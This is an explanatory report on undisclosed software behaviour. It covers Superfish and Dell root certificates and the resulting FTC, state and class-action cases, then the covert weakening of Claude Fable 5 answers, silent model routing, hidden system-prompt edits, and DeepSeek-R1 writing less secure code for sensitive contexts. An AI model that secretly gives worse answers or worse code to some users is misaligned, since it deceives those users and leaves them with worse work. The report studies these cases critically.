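Techdirt reported the deletion in *Lenovo Quietly Deletes That Bit About 'No Security Concerns' To Superfish* (2015) and covered the interview in *Lenovo CTO Claims Concerns Over Superfish Are Simply 'Theoretical'* (2015). Hortensius added that Lenovo had no sign of anything "nefarious". That may have been true, but Graham had already told Ars Technica that the certificate worked against Google's website, even in Chrome. Lenovo apologized in a statement (2015) that still described the main problem as customer complaints. Lenovo's *SuperFish Vulnerability* (2015), a security advisory first issued on February 20, rated the severity as high.

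Lenovo's claim that it had not known until February 19 is hard to reconcile with the bank manager's complaint, if the lawsuit describes it correctly. By that date, Lenovo had also been installing a version of the software without the root certificate for at least two months. Lenovo may have meant only that it had not known about the shared key and its password, which became public that day.

Lenovo's suppliers admitted even less. Superfish told reporters that "at no time were consumers vulnerable". It later said that a third party had unintentionally caused the problem, according to The Next Web's *US government urges Lenovo users to remove Superfish* (2015). Komodia blamed the companies that used its tool. Rogers and Valsorda pointed out that this would mean 14 companies had independently introduced the same flaw. Komodia later updated its software.

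The cleanup was faster. On February 20 Lenovo released a tool that removed both the program and the certificate, and the US government urged people to use it. Hortensius wrote in an open letter that Microsoft, McAfee and Symantec had updated their antivirus products to remove VisualDiscovery automatically (Lenovo (2015)). He added that this would also protect laptops still in stock, because the antivirus program would run soon after the buyer first turned the laptop on. This mattered because stores were still selling some laptops with the first version as late as June.

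At the end of February, Lenovo promised to preinstall far fewer programs and to publish an explanation of what each one did. It also offered affected customers six months of McAfee's security service for free.

### Dell's root certificate

In November 2015, nine months after the Superfish disclosure, researchers found that Dell had also put a root certificate and its private key on customers' computers. The certificate, called eDellRoot, came with Dell Foundation Services, a preinstalled support program. Dell (2015) said the certificate was meant to identify a customer's computer model to its support website so that staff could help more quickly. It was not for advertising, and Dell was not using it to intercept traffic.

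The security risk was still much the same. Duo's *Dude, You Got Dell d* shows that the program installed eDellRoot from a file built into one of its components, so every copy of that component contained the same key. An attacker who extracted the key could impersonate websites, read encrypted traffic and sign malware, according to CERT/CC's *Dell Foundation Services installs root certificate and private key (eDellRoot)* (2015). Users had to remove both the certificate and the component that installed it, because the program could otherwise install the certificate again.

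Dell had introduced the eDellRoot certificate in an update on August 18, 2015, six months after Superfish made headlines. It also installed the certificate at the factory on some computers from November 20 to 23 (US-CERT, 2015). A Dell bought without the flaw in the spring could therefore have received it through the August update.

Dell's response was quicker and franker than Lenovo's. On the day Dell said it had learned of the problem, it admitted that the certificate had created a vulnerability, expressed regret, and thanked three people by name for reporting it. (Lenovo's advisory on Superfish listed nobody under "Acknowledgements".) The next day, Dell began sending out an update to remove the certificate.

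One of the three, Hanno Böck, also alerted Dell to a second certificate with the same problem, DSDTestProvider. Dell said this one affected only customers who had used a feature of its support website between October 20 and November 24, and that it did not come from preinstalled software. However, CERT/CC's *Dell System Detect installs root certificate and private key (DSDTestProvider)* (2015) describes the program that installed it as preinstalled. On November 30 Microsoft added both certificates to a list of certificates that Windows must not trust, which made them useless to attackers on any computer that received the list.

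## 2015 to 2019: the federal, state and class actions against Lenovo

Lenovo's customers sued first, filing proposed class actions in nine federal districts, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Appointing Interim Lead Counsel* (2015). In June 2015 a judicial panel transferred the cases to that court, which combined all 27. The FTC and 32 states announced their settlements with Lenovo on September 5, 2017, and the class action ended in April 2019.

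None of these cases went to trial, but they produced more legal analysis than the Sony BMG cases had. A federal judge decided which of the customers' claims could go ahead, and two FTC commissioners disagreed in writing about when a company's silence is deceptive.

### The FTC's case

The FTC made three charges, one of deception and two of unfairness. It named only Lenovo, although Superfish had written VisualDiscovery and Komodia had supplied the flawed interception tool.

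The deception charge was about the one-time pop-up, which promoted VisualDiscovery's shopping features but did not mention the interception or the browsing data sent to Superfish. The FTC alleged that these facts would have mattered to people deciding whether to use the program.

The second charge was that Lenovo had unfairly preinstalled interception software without adequate notice or informed consent. An unfairness charge requires an injury, so the FTC argued that going online is a central use of a laptop and that VisualDiscovery made many websites load slowly, display incorrectly or fail to load. One customer could not log on to his employer's private network because the network did not recognize Superfish's certificate. Customers could not easily avoid the injury, since the opt-out link stopped only the ads. The FTC did not rely on the program's security flaws for this charge, so it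 could have brought the same charge against an interception program without those flaws.

The third charge, which concerned the flaws, was that Lenovo had failed to take reasonable measures to assess and address the security risks of other companies' software on its laptops. Lenovo had no written security standards for such software and did not properly train the employees who tested it. Its contract did not require Superfish to protect customers' information. Lenovo never asked how Superfish tested its code, and it never asked about Komodia's tool despite Superfish's warning. The FTC alleged that Lenovo could have found the flaws beforehand with readily available and fairly cheap checks.

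The FTC could have brought this third charge even if Lenovo had described the interception fully and prominently before anyone bought a laptop, because customers would still have had no way of knowing that Lenovo had not checked the code. With that disclosure, the first two charges would probably have failed.

### A tractor, a sugar pill and a slow car

The FTC had only two commissioners at the time, Acting Chairman Maureen Ohlhausen and Terrell McSweeny. Both voted for the complaint and the settlement, but each wrote a separate statement about the deception charge. They disagreed about how to apply *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984), an FTC decision about gasoline-powered tractors.

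Heat from the engine could boil the fuel in International Harvester's tractors, and if the driver then opened the fuel cap, the fuel could shoot up to 20 feet. WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini, reports that the FTC found about 90 such incidents, including 12 serious injuries and one death. The company knew about the danger and had not adequately warned its customers. The FTC had to decide whether this failure was deceptive, unfair or both, and it used the case to set out general rules.

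A seller can deceive people with a half-truth, a true statement that leaves a misleading impression the seller does not correct. *Statement of Acting Chairman Maureen K. Ohlhausen* (2017) gives the example of an advertisement stating that many people who take a certain sugar pill do not die of cancer, which is true but suggests that the pill helps prevent such deaths. WSGR Data Advisor gives the example of a seller who advertises a 30-day money-back guarantee without mentioning a 50 percent restocking fee.

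A seller can also deceive by saying nothing, because offering a product for sale implies that it is reasonably fit for its intended use and free of gross safety hazards. Ohlhausen's example is a normal-looking car that can go no faster than 35 miles per hour. Buyers expect to be able to drive a car on a highway, so the dealer has to tell them that this one can't. The dealer does not have to tell them that some people find the seatbelt warning annoyingly loud, because buyers have no particular expectations about seatbelt warnings and the car is still fit to drive.

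Any other silence is a pure omission, and buyers cannot reasonably read any particular meaning into it. The FTC gave two reasons for not treating pure omissions as deceptive. Customers can be mistaken about almost anything, so nearly every silence would mislead someone. A seller may also have left something out without deciding to, in which case there is little reason to think an order would help.

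A pure omission can still be unfair, but the FTC must then meet the separate test for unfairness, which includes proving injury. In the tractor case, the FTC found the failure to warn unfair because the injuries were severe and a warning would have cost little.

Ohlhausen wanted to keep these categories separate. Some customer might like to know almost anything about a product, and if the FTC could call every omission a customer disliked deceptive, it would never have to prove injury.

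### Interception, pop-ups and slow browsing

Both commissioners thought Lenovo had deceived customers by hiding the interception. The FTC had charged this as a half-truth, based on the pop-up's cheerful text. Ohlhausen thought the FTC could also have applied the reasoning from the slow car example, because a program that disables a browser's main security check is a gross hazard and unfit for use.

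The choice between these theories matters for other cases of concealed functionality, because a company has to correct a misleading impression of a program only if its own advertising created that impression. If Lenovo had left out the pop-up, the FTC would have had to argue that the interception made the product unfit or that the silence was unfair.

The commissioners disagreed about whether Lenovo had also deceived customers by not telling them that VisualDiscovery would show pop-up ads every time they visited a shopping site and would slow down their browsing. McSweeny (2017), in *Statement of Commissioner Terrell McSweeny in the Matter of Lenovo, Inc*, argued that it had, and that these effects altered "the very internet experience for which most consumers buy a computer". She thought most customers would have kept the program turned off if they had understood it and known how.

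Ohlhausen replied that Lenovo had disclosed the advertising, although it could have done so better. She argued that people who expect anything from advertising software probably expect it to be intrusive, which is why so many use ad blockers. In her view, the ads and the slowdown may have irritated customers but did not make VisualDiscovery unfit for its purpose.

Much of this disagreement comes from comparing VisualDiscovery with different products. Ohlhausen asked what people expect from advertising software, and McSweeny asked what they expect from a computer. McSweeny's question fits the sale better, because these customers had chosen a laptop and most had never heard of the advertising program on it. But the same reasoning could also be used against ordinary preinstalled software. WSGR Data Advisor notes that new computers and phones often come with marketing software that affects performance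 somewhat, so a reasonable buyer should expect some of it. VisualDiscovery, however, cut download speeds by almost 25 percent, which is a lot to expect.

Ohlhausen's claim that Lenovo had disclosed the ads is weaker. The pop-up text the FTC quoted does not mention advertising, and customers saw it only after buying the laptop.

Ohlhausen noted that the outcome did not depend on settling this disagreement, and nobody has since settled it with regard to Lenovo. Another vendor could not tell from the case whether it must disclose a preinstalled program that is merely annoying.

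### Consent apart from the license

The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* included no fine, and Lenovo neither admitted nor denied the allegations. After 30 days of public comment, the FTC voted 2–0 to make the order final.

The order covers preinstalled programs that insert ads into web browsing or send personal information to anyone other than the customer. It prohibits Lenovo from misrepresenting what these programs do. Lenovo can't preinstall one unless Lenovo or the supplier will get the customer's consent before the program first runs.

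Customers must get the relevant facts separately from any EULA, privacy policy or terms of use. If the program shows ads, they must learn how often and in what circumstances. If it sends out personal information, they must learn what kinds it sends, what the recipient will share, with whom, and why. They must then take some action to authorize the program.

Lenovo or the supplier must also explain how to withdraw consent and give customers a reasonable and effective way to stop or remove everything the program does. An opt-out like VisualDiscovery's would not meet this requirement.

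To address the third charge, Lenovo had to set up a written security program for the software it preinstalls and put at least one employee in charge of it. The program must include a risk assessment, safeguards, and regular testing or monitoring of those safeguards. Lenovo must choose suppliers that can maintain good security and require them by contract to do so. An independent expert must assess the program after the first 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. FTC staff may also pose as customers to check on Lenovo.

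The order exempts a good deal of software:

- Neither the consent rules nor the security program cover device drivers, operating systems, software that comes with the operating system, or system software for configuring, optimizing or maintaining a computer.
- The consent rules do not cover browsers, antivirus programs, parental controls or other security software.
- A program that shows no ads does not need consent to send personal information if it sends the information only for certain purposes, such as performing a function the customer asked for or finding faults in the program.
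- Smartphones, servers, tablets sold without a keyboard, and computers sold to companies with more than 1,000 employees are outside the order.

Some of these exemptions make sense, because a browser has to send information to websites and a customer who had to approve every driver would soon stop reading the notices. But Lenovo could also preinstall one of the parental controls or security products built on Komodia's flawed tool without following the consent rules, although it would still have to check the product under the security program. Lenovo could argue that a program like the one that installed Dell's eDellRoot certificate was system software for maintaining a computer, and therefore exempt from both the consent rules and the security program.

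The required disclosures also oddly omit interception, the one thing both commissioners agreed Lenovo had deceptively hidden. They cover advertising and the sending of personal information, so a program that decrypted web traffic on the laptop but showed no ads and sent nothing extra to its maker would probably not need consent. Lenovo must disclose ads and how often they appear, so on advertising the order gave McSweeny much of what the complaint had not.

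### The payment to the states

The 32 states shared $3.5 million, less than $5 for each laptop sold in the United States with VisualDiscovery on it. A committee of California, Connecticut, Illinois and Pennsylvania decided how to divide the money. The Idaho Attorney General's *Consent Judgment* gives that state's share as $57,739.02.

The states' agreement sets nearly the same rules for Lenovo's future conduct as the FTC's, also for 20 years. It lets a state ask its own court to punish a violation and demand copies of the outside assessments. Lenovo again admitted nothing. The states did not approve of its conduct and left customers free to pursue their own lawsuits.

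### Which of the customers' claims survived

The customers made twelve claims against Lenovo. Lenovo asked Judge Ronald Whyte to dismiss all of them, and Whyte ruled in October 2016 in the *Order Granting in Part Motion to Dismiss and Motion for Class Certification* (2016). When deciding a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim.

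Whyte first decided that the customers could not sue over the security flaws. A federal lawsuit requires an actual or imminent injury, and the customers had not alleged that anyone had hacked them. They could sue over slower laptops, lost privacy, and having paid too much. The FTC's third charge could cover the danger from the security flaws because a practice can be unfair even if it is only likely to cause substantial injury.

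| Claim against Lenovo | Result in October 2016 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| California consumer protection laws (two claims) | Survived | Lenovo may have had a duty to disclose what only it and Superfish knew |
| Federal and California computer crime laws (two claims) | Survived | Lenovo allegedly conspired to give Superfish access after the sale |
| California privacy law | Survived | It covers those who help someone else intercept communications |
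| Interference with property, California and New York (two claims) | Survived | The program allegedly made the laptops measurably worse |
| Federal wiretap law | Dismissed | The customers alleged that Superfish, not Lenovo, had intercepted their data |
| California spyware law | Dismissed | Lenovo still owned the laptops when it installed the program |
| Negligence, California and New York (two claims) | Dismissed | Buyers of a product that works badly must generally rely on contract law |
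| New York consumer protection law | Dismissed | Paying too much was not enough of an injury by itself |

California's spyware law prohibits anyone who is not an "authorized user" from putting software on a consumer's computer for certain purposes, and the owner of a computer is an authorized user. Lenovo still owned the laptops when it installed VisualDiscovery, so under the ruling it had a defense that a stranger who installed the same program after the sale would not have had.

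Lenovo made a similar argument about the federal computer crime law, but Whyte rejected it. He reasoned that the customers were alleging that Lenovo had agreed to let Superfish access laptops they already owned, not complaining about what Lenovo did to machines it still owned.

Lenovo also argued that a manufacturer has no duty to volunteer information unless it has made a false statement or the product is unsafe. Some federal courts had read California law this way, but a California appeals court had recently rejected that reading in a case about faulty Hewlett-Packard displays, and Whyte followed the appeals court. Under that ruling, a manufacturer can have a duty to disclose an important fact that it knows and its customers do not. The customers alleged that Lenovo and Superfish had agreed to make the installation "as silent as we can make it", and that Lenovo's own tests had shown performance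 problems before the laptops shipped.

California law, as Whyte applied it, was broader than Ohlhausen's view of deception. A customer could sue over an important fact the manufacturer had withheld, even if the manufacturer had said nothing misleading and the product still worked.

### Who could sue as a group

Few people would sue on their own over a slow laptop, so it mattered a great deal whether the customers could sue as a class. In August 2016, Lenovo opposed a class action, arguing that the case was "about a theoretical software security vulnerability that never materialized", according to the legal news service Mealey's (2016).

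Whyte allowed the consumer protection claims to go ahead as a class action. Lenovo had not told any of the buyers about VisualDiscovery before the sale, so a court could decide for all of them at once whether that was deceptive. Buyers had been entitled to the same information whether or not their laptops had slowed down.

The unauthorized access claims, by contrast, would require each customer to show that Superfish had actually accessed their laptop. Lenovo had evidence that about 10 percent of users uninstalled the program immediately, and others might never have browsed the web. Whyte thought a court would have to examine these circumstances one customer at a time.

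The judge therefore certified two classes, a nationwide class of people who had bought from sellers other than Lenovo and a class of California buyers. The judge excluded people outside California who had bought directly from Lenovo, because their sales agreement specified New York law and their claims under it were either dismissed or unsuitable for a class. Concealment was easier to prove for a whole group than intrusion was.

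The customers brought the New York consumer claim again, but a new judge, Haywood Gilliam, dismissed it a second time in January 2018 (*Order Granting Defendant Lenovo's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, 2018). None of the remaining plaintiffs lived in New York or had described a deceptive sale there, and they had not alleged that their own laptops had slowed down. Gilliam gave them a last chance to fix these problems, but the case settled first.

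### $8.3 million

Superfish settled with the customers before Lenovo did. It paid $1 million and agreed to supply documents and witnesses, which helped the customers' lawyers build their case against Lenovo. The lawyers reviewed more than 100,000 pages and questioned eight Lenovo employees under oath. Superfish later dissolved, so the customers might have gotten nothing from it if they had waited.

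Lenovo agreed in April 2018 to pay $7.3 million, which brought the fund to $8.3 million. According to Sortor (2018), a report on the proposed deal, the customers' lawyers said the fund was 24 percent of the $35 million they might have won at trial in a "best case". The $35 million was the lawyers' own estimate, and they had little reason to make it high because they wanted a judge to approve the settlement.

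Gilliam approved the settlement on April 24, 2019, in the court's *Order Granting Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2019). The settlement covered about 797,000 buyers, including those who bought directly from Lenovo. By the deadline, the administrator had received 130,058 claims, or about one for every six buyers. Only one person objected, because they thought the amount was too low.

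People who filed a simple claim could expect at least $45, and those with documented losses could recover up to $750. The lawyers received $2.49 million in fees and about $341,000 in costs, and the four named plaintiffs received $5,000 each. That left about $5.4 million before administrative costs, or roughly $42 per claim, so the $45 estimate was presumably based on the administrator rejecting some claims. If every buyer had filed a claim, the average payment would have been about $7.

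### The two federal orders compared

The FTC's orders against Sony BMG and Lenovo were ten years apart, and each closely follows the product that prompted it.

| | Sony BMG, 2007 | Lenovo, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | On the package, and on the screen before installation | Before the program first runs, separate from any license; not required on the box |
| Consent | A click on a clearly labeled button before installation | An action that authorizes the program before it runs |
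| Cloaking | Banned, even if disclosed | No specific ban |
| Removal | A reasonable and effective uninstaller | A reasonable and effective way to stop or remove everything the program does |
| Testing | Not required | A security program with regular testing or monitoring of its safeguards |
| Audits | Not required | An outside assessment after 180 days, then every two years for 20 years |

The Lenovo order has a weaker notice requirement than the Sony BMG order, because it let Lenovo wait to disclose the software until the customer had taken the laptop home. The difference is partly justified, because a laptop still works if its owner refuses an advertising program, while some of Sony BMG's discs would not play on a computer without the software. But a shopper comparing two laptops in a store would not know which came with adware.

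The absence of a cloaking ban probably reflects the facts, since VisualDiscovery was not a rootkit.

The last two rows show the largest change. The FTC had not charged Sony BMG with failing to test its software, but by 2017 it was willing to bring that kind of charge, which led to the security program and outside assessments. A company that shipped a supplier's code could no longer assume that ignorance of the code's flaws would protect it from the FTC. No court has tested this theory in either case, and the FTC applied it to a company whose own supplier had warned it. It is less clear what the agency would have done if Superfish had not told Lenovo about Komodia.

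The FTC brought another case about a supplier's preinstalled software in 2018. BLU, an American phone brand, had licensed software from the Chinese company ADUPS since at least 2015 to deliver updates to its phones, according to the FTC (2018). The FTC alleged that ADUPS collected sensitive personal information it did not need for that job, and that its software had flaws that could give attackers full access to a phone. The information included the contents of text messages and real-time locations, according to *Mobile Phone Maker BLU Settles FTC Privacy and Data Security Claims*, by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth. After news reports in November 2016, BLU told customers that ADUPS had stopped the unexpected collection, but the FTC alleged that BLU let ADUPS keep operating on older phones without adequate oversight. BLU had also claimed that it limited outside companies to the information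 they needed and had "appropriate" security procedures. The FTC charged that both claims were false, so it did not have to establish what BLU's silence implied. The settlement became final in September 2018.

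## 2025 to 2026: AI developers' undisclosed changes to their own models

The main recent case of a hidden function in a hosted AI model is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. Anthropic had made the model give weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI, without telling users. It disclosed this on page 13 of a 319-page document. The next day, after an outcry, it said it would make the restriction visible.

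Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5 but different safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners because of the harm it could do in areas such as hacking. Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5 for topics that Anthropic considers risky. The hidden restriction was one of Fable 5's safeguards. Like XCP's rootkit, it was part of the product at release rather than added in a later update.

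### What Anthropic disclosed, and where

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), listed three areas that the classifiers covered: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using Claude's answers to train a competing model). If a request fell into one of these areas, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer it. Anthropic promised to inform users whenever this happened.

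A fourth area appeared only in the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests, limits and safeguards. Anthropic replaced the original passage on June 11, so the version now online, *System Card* (2026), lacks it, but critics had already copied it. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay posted the day after the release, reproduces the whole passage, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes most of it in the same words on his blog.

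The passage concerned "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models. Anthropic's examples were the systems that prepare and run a model's first and longest round of training, the infrastructure for spreading training across many machines, and the design of specialized AI chips. It estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. Customers could not check this estimate because they would not know when the safeguard had affected them.

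Fable 5 would answer these requests with reduced effectiveness instead of handing them over to another model. Anthropic wrote that this would "not be visible to the user".

Some news reports described the restriction incorrectly. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable 5 quietly sent requests to a lesser model and that the documentation did not mention the restriction. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, also described a silent switch to a less capable model. The original passage contradicts both accounts of the switch and Engadget's claim about the documentation. Fortune's Sharon Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, described the restriction correctly.

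| Subject of the request | Which model answered | What the user saw |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation | Opus 4.8 | A notice |
| Frontier LLM development, at launch | Fable 5, weakened | An ordinary answer |
| Frontier LLM development, after the change | Opus 4.8 | A notice |

### Three ways to weaken an answer

Anthropic named three methods as examples, without specifying which it used.

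The simplest method is prompt modification, which changes the text that reaches the model. For instance, a developer could add an instruction to give only general advice.

The second method uses a steering vector. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, h. Researchers can find a direction in these numbers, v, that corresponds to some trait, for example by comparing the lists for text with and without that trait. While the model is running, the developer leaves its stored weights unchanged but replaces h with h + αv, where α sets how strongly to push the model toward the trait, or away from it if α is negative.

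The third is parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small set of additional weights. In a common version, the developer leaves a large table of weights, W, unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables, B and A, so the model runs on W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many. An addition this small takes little storage, and the developer can switch it on for some requests and off for others.

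With any of these methods, the user could still get a fluent, plausible answer, and Anthropic did not say how much worse it would be. In the amended card, Anthropic describes the first safeguard as a "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and what looked like distress in the model. The released version did not increase the signs of distress. The weakening was therefore deliberate, since Anthropic had tested and adjusted it before release.

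### Why Anthropic restricted the model, and why it hid this

Anthropic said it was concerned that Fable 5 would help other developers build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards, though it said it was uncertain how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but such terms do little to stop people willing to break them. Anthropic argued that a technical restriction would avoid speeding up those people's work.

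These reasons explain the restriction, but not why Anthropic hid it. The company explained the secrecy only when it was abandoning it, in a statement that Willison reproduces. People can probe a visible safeguard, so the developer needs time to make it robust. The company said a hidden safeguard could be targeted more narrowly, which let it release the model quickly while blocking very few harmless requests.

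If a notice appears when someone asks for help with a forbidden training system, they can reword the request until the notice stops appearing, learning something about the classifier from each attempt. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* mentions an automated attack by the UK's AI Security Institute that works this way, evolving prompts according to whether a classifier flags them. Without a notice, the person has to judge whether the answer is worse than it should be, which is much harder. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thought that a visible safeguard would therefore have to block a much wider range of requests.

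Anthropic did not hide its safeguards against hacking and biological weapons, where the danger seems greater, which is odd if hiding a safeguard makes it more secure. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises this question but does not answer it. Anthropic's later statement suggests that the company chose the hidden version because it was quicker to get ready. That is a weaker justification than security, since Anthropic could have released the model later.

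After the reversal, a spokesperson gave Quiroz-Gutierrez another reason. The United States and its allies had an advantage in advanced chips and the software that runs on them, the spokesperson said, and Claude should not help foreign adversaries catch up. This may well have been a motive from the start, but customers who read the card in June would not have learned of it, because the original passage did not mention foreign adversaries or national security.

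### The researchers' objections

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly published models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to restrict its product. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he called the visible filters for hacking and biology frustrating but consistent. He objected to a model becoming less intelligent without his being told, and asked why AI research did not get a classifier and a notice, as hacking and biology did. He wrote that he could no longer trust the best model in the world with his work.

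This loss of trust spread well beyond the requests that Anthropic meant to weaken. Much AI safety research involves training models or studying how they work, which is close to what the classifiers were meant to detect. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that, of the many such researchers consulted, almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, and they were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all. Mowshowitz noted that if the safeguard affected 0.03 percent of requests but people worried about it in 3 percent, they would suspect a hundred requests for every one weakened. He thought it would have been less disruptive to downgrade ten times as many requests openly.

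Users also could not report the hidden safeguard's mistakes, because they could not see them. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, published by Understanding AI, reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the release triggered a visible downgrade to Opus 4.8. Users can complain about an error like that. If the hidden safeguard had caught a harmless question about machine learning, the user would only have seen a disappointing answer. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* adds that Anthropic could later have widened the restriction, and outsiders could not have distinguished this from an ordinary decline in quality.

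Others doubted the motive. Jeremy Howard, head of the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for advanced AI research while holding others back. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote, according to Goldman, that this "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. The policy was also awkwardly similar to a danger assessed in the system card, that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developer did not intend, might undermine research at other AI companies.

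Mowshowitz agreed that hiding the safeguard was a serious mistake but thought some critics overreacted. He argued that every AI company suppresses some output in ways users can't see, since training shapes what a model will and won't write. This is true, but limits from training usually affect everyone who asks the same thing, so researchers can test for them. Fable 5's limit applied only when a classifier flagged a request, so the model could do well on every public test and still underperform on a particular customer's project.

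### From hidden to visible

Late on June 10, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. It apologized and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff." It would send requests about frontier LLM development to Opus 4.8 and notify the user each time. Businesses that connect their own software to the model would get a refusal with a reason. Anthropic's developer documentation now lists "frontier_llm" as a refusal category.

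The restriction remained, although Willison thought Anthropic should have dropped it entirely. The company warned that it might block more harmless requests while it refined the classifiers. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* had already been downgraded while checking doubtful mathematics in a published machine learning paper. The answer was good enough that he would not have realized he had been switched without the notice.

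Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12 because of a US export control directive, but the visible safeguard was still in place after the model returned. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page from the fall, explains that a notice appears and that each response is labeled with the model that wrote it. Users can also turn off automatic switching, and a blocked request then pauses the conversation. The page lists frontier LLM development among the categories with the lowest false alarm rates as of September 2026. This suggests that a visible safeguard in this area could be reasonably precise, but Anthropic published no such rate for the hidden safeguard, so the two cannot be compared on this measure.

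The amended system card is a poor record of what happened. Its list of changes includes Anthropic's replacement of the initial safeguards with ones that switch to an Opus model, but omits the fact that users could not see the initial ones. Readers have to follow a link to the company's announcement to learn that. The card's original wording survives because other people quoted it.

### Notice or fine print?

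Anthropic had publicly disclosed Fable 5's hidden safeguard in the model's card before anyone caught it. The passage was specific and stated plainly that users would not see the safeguard working. Willison found it through a post by Jonathon Ready titled "If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know". By contrast, the license for XCP had never mentioned a hidden driver, and Russinovich needed a debugger to trace one.

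But few customers read page 13 of a technical report. A EULA at least appears on screen before installation, even if most people click past it. Customers were more likely to read the launch announcement, which left a false impression. Anthropic's promise to inform users was accurate for the three areas it listed, but readers would naturally assume the list was complete.

The card's fine print also disclosed only the general policy, not when it was applied. Someone who had read all 319 pages still could not tell whether a particular answer had been weakened.

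For most customers, this disclosure was closer to a EULA than to notice, and in one respect worse, because they could use the product without ever being shown the document. It did give specialists notice, and their reaction protected everyone else within two days. That protection depended on Anthropic's willingness to write the paragraph. Without it, probably no one would have found the safeguard so quickly. Unfortunately, other developers could conclude that it is safer to disclose less.

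### Instructions, routing and settings

Other developers have changed different parts of the system that produces a model's answers. The system prompt is the easiest to change because it is ordinary text. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI blamed another unauthorized change to the prompt, promised stricter review and began publishing Grok's system prompts. Both edits were deliberate, and outsiders have only xAI's word that the company had not approved them.

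A developer can also leave a model unchanged and send the user's messages to a different one. In September 2025, ChatGPT users who had selected GPT-4o noticed changes of tone mid-conversation. OpenAI was sending some of their messages to a version of its newer model, GPT-5. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the company was testing a system that switched models, one message at a time, when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. He said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Earlier that month, OpenAI had announced that it would soon send conversations showing signs of acute distress to a different kind of model. As with Fable 5, the company had disclosed a policy, but users could not readily see when it applied to them. The stated purpose was to protect vulnerable people, but many of those affected were adults who had paid to choose their model.

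In March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default effort setting in Claude Code, its programming tool, from high to medium because some users were waiting too long for responses. The setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The model's weights stayed the same, and users could raise the setting again, but many knew only that the tool seemed to have become worse. Goldman describes a wave of complaints about changes the company had rolled out quietly. Anthropic restored the higher default in April and later published an explanation, in which it also blamed a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning and an instruction to give shorter answers. Anthropic had lowered the effort deliberately and had not intended the bug, but the two would have looked much the same to a programmer whose code had stopped working.

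### Where the weights came from

When Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, announced its model Composer 2 in March 2026, it did not mention that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer soon spotted Kimi's name in a model identifier that Cursor's service was using. Cursor confirmed the connection, said that most of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into its own additional training, and admitted that it should have mentioned Kimi from the start. Moonshot said the use was authorized. Cursor knew the model's origin when it made the announcement. The complaint was about that origin, not about any harmful behavior, but origin can matter to customers, such as a business with rules about which countries' software it may use.

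Downloadable weights can also contain behavior that users haven't been told about. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike published a study that tested whether DeepSeek-R1, a downloadable Chinese model, wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned a subject that is politically sensitive in China. CrowdStrike ran the full model itself, so any filters on DeepSeek's own service could not affect the results.

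The researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 contexts, such as a statement about who the code was for, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Without any of the sensitive contexts, 19 percent of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. The rate was 27.2 percent when the prompt said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the task. DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning.

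An increase from 19 to 27.2 percent is about 43 percent in relative terms, large enough to matter to anyone relying on the code. But CrowdStrike's headline figure, an increase of "up to 50%", is the largest effect out of more than a hundred contexts and likely overstates the typical one. One company's results on one model also need independent replication, which other researchers can attempt because the weights are public.

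CrowdStrike did not show that DeepSeek intended any of this. It suggested that the insecure code might be a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese rules on political content. If the model learned to associate certain groups with something bad, it might do worse work for them even if no one planned it. If so, DeepSeek may not have known about the effect, which would be closer to an undiscovered defect than to XCP's cloaking. The refusals are easier to attribute to deliberate training, because Chinese law requires AI services to avoid certain political content.

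### A change in behavior that nobody intended

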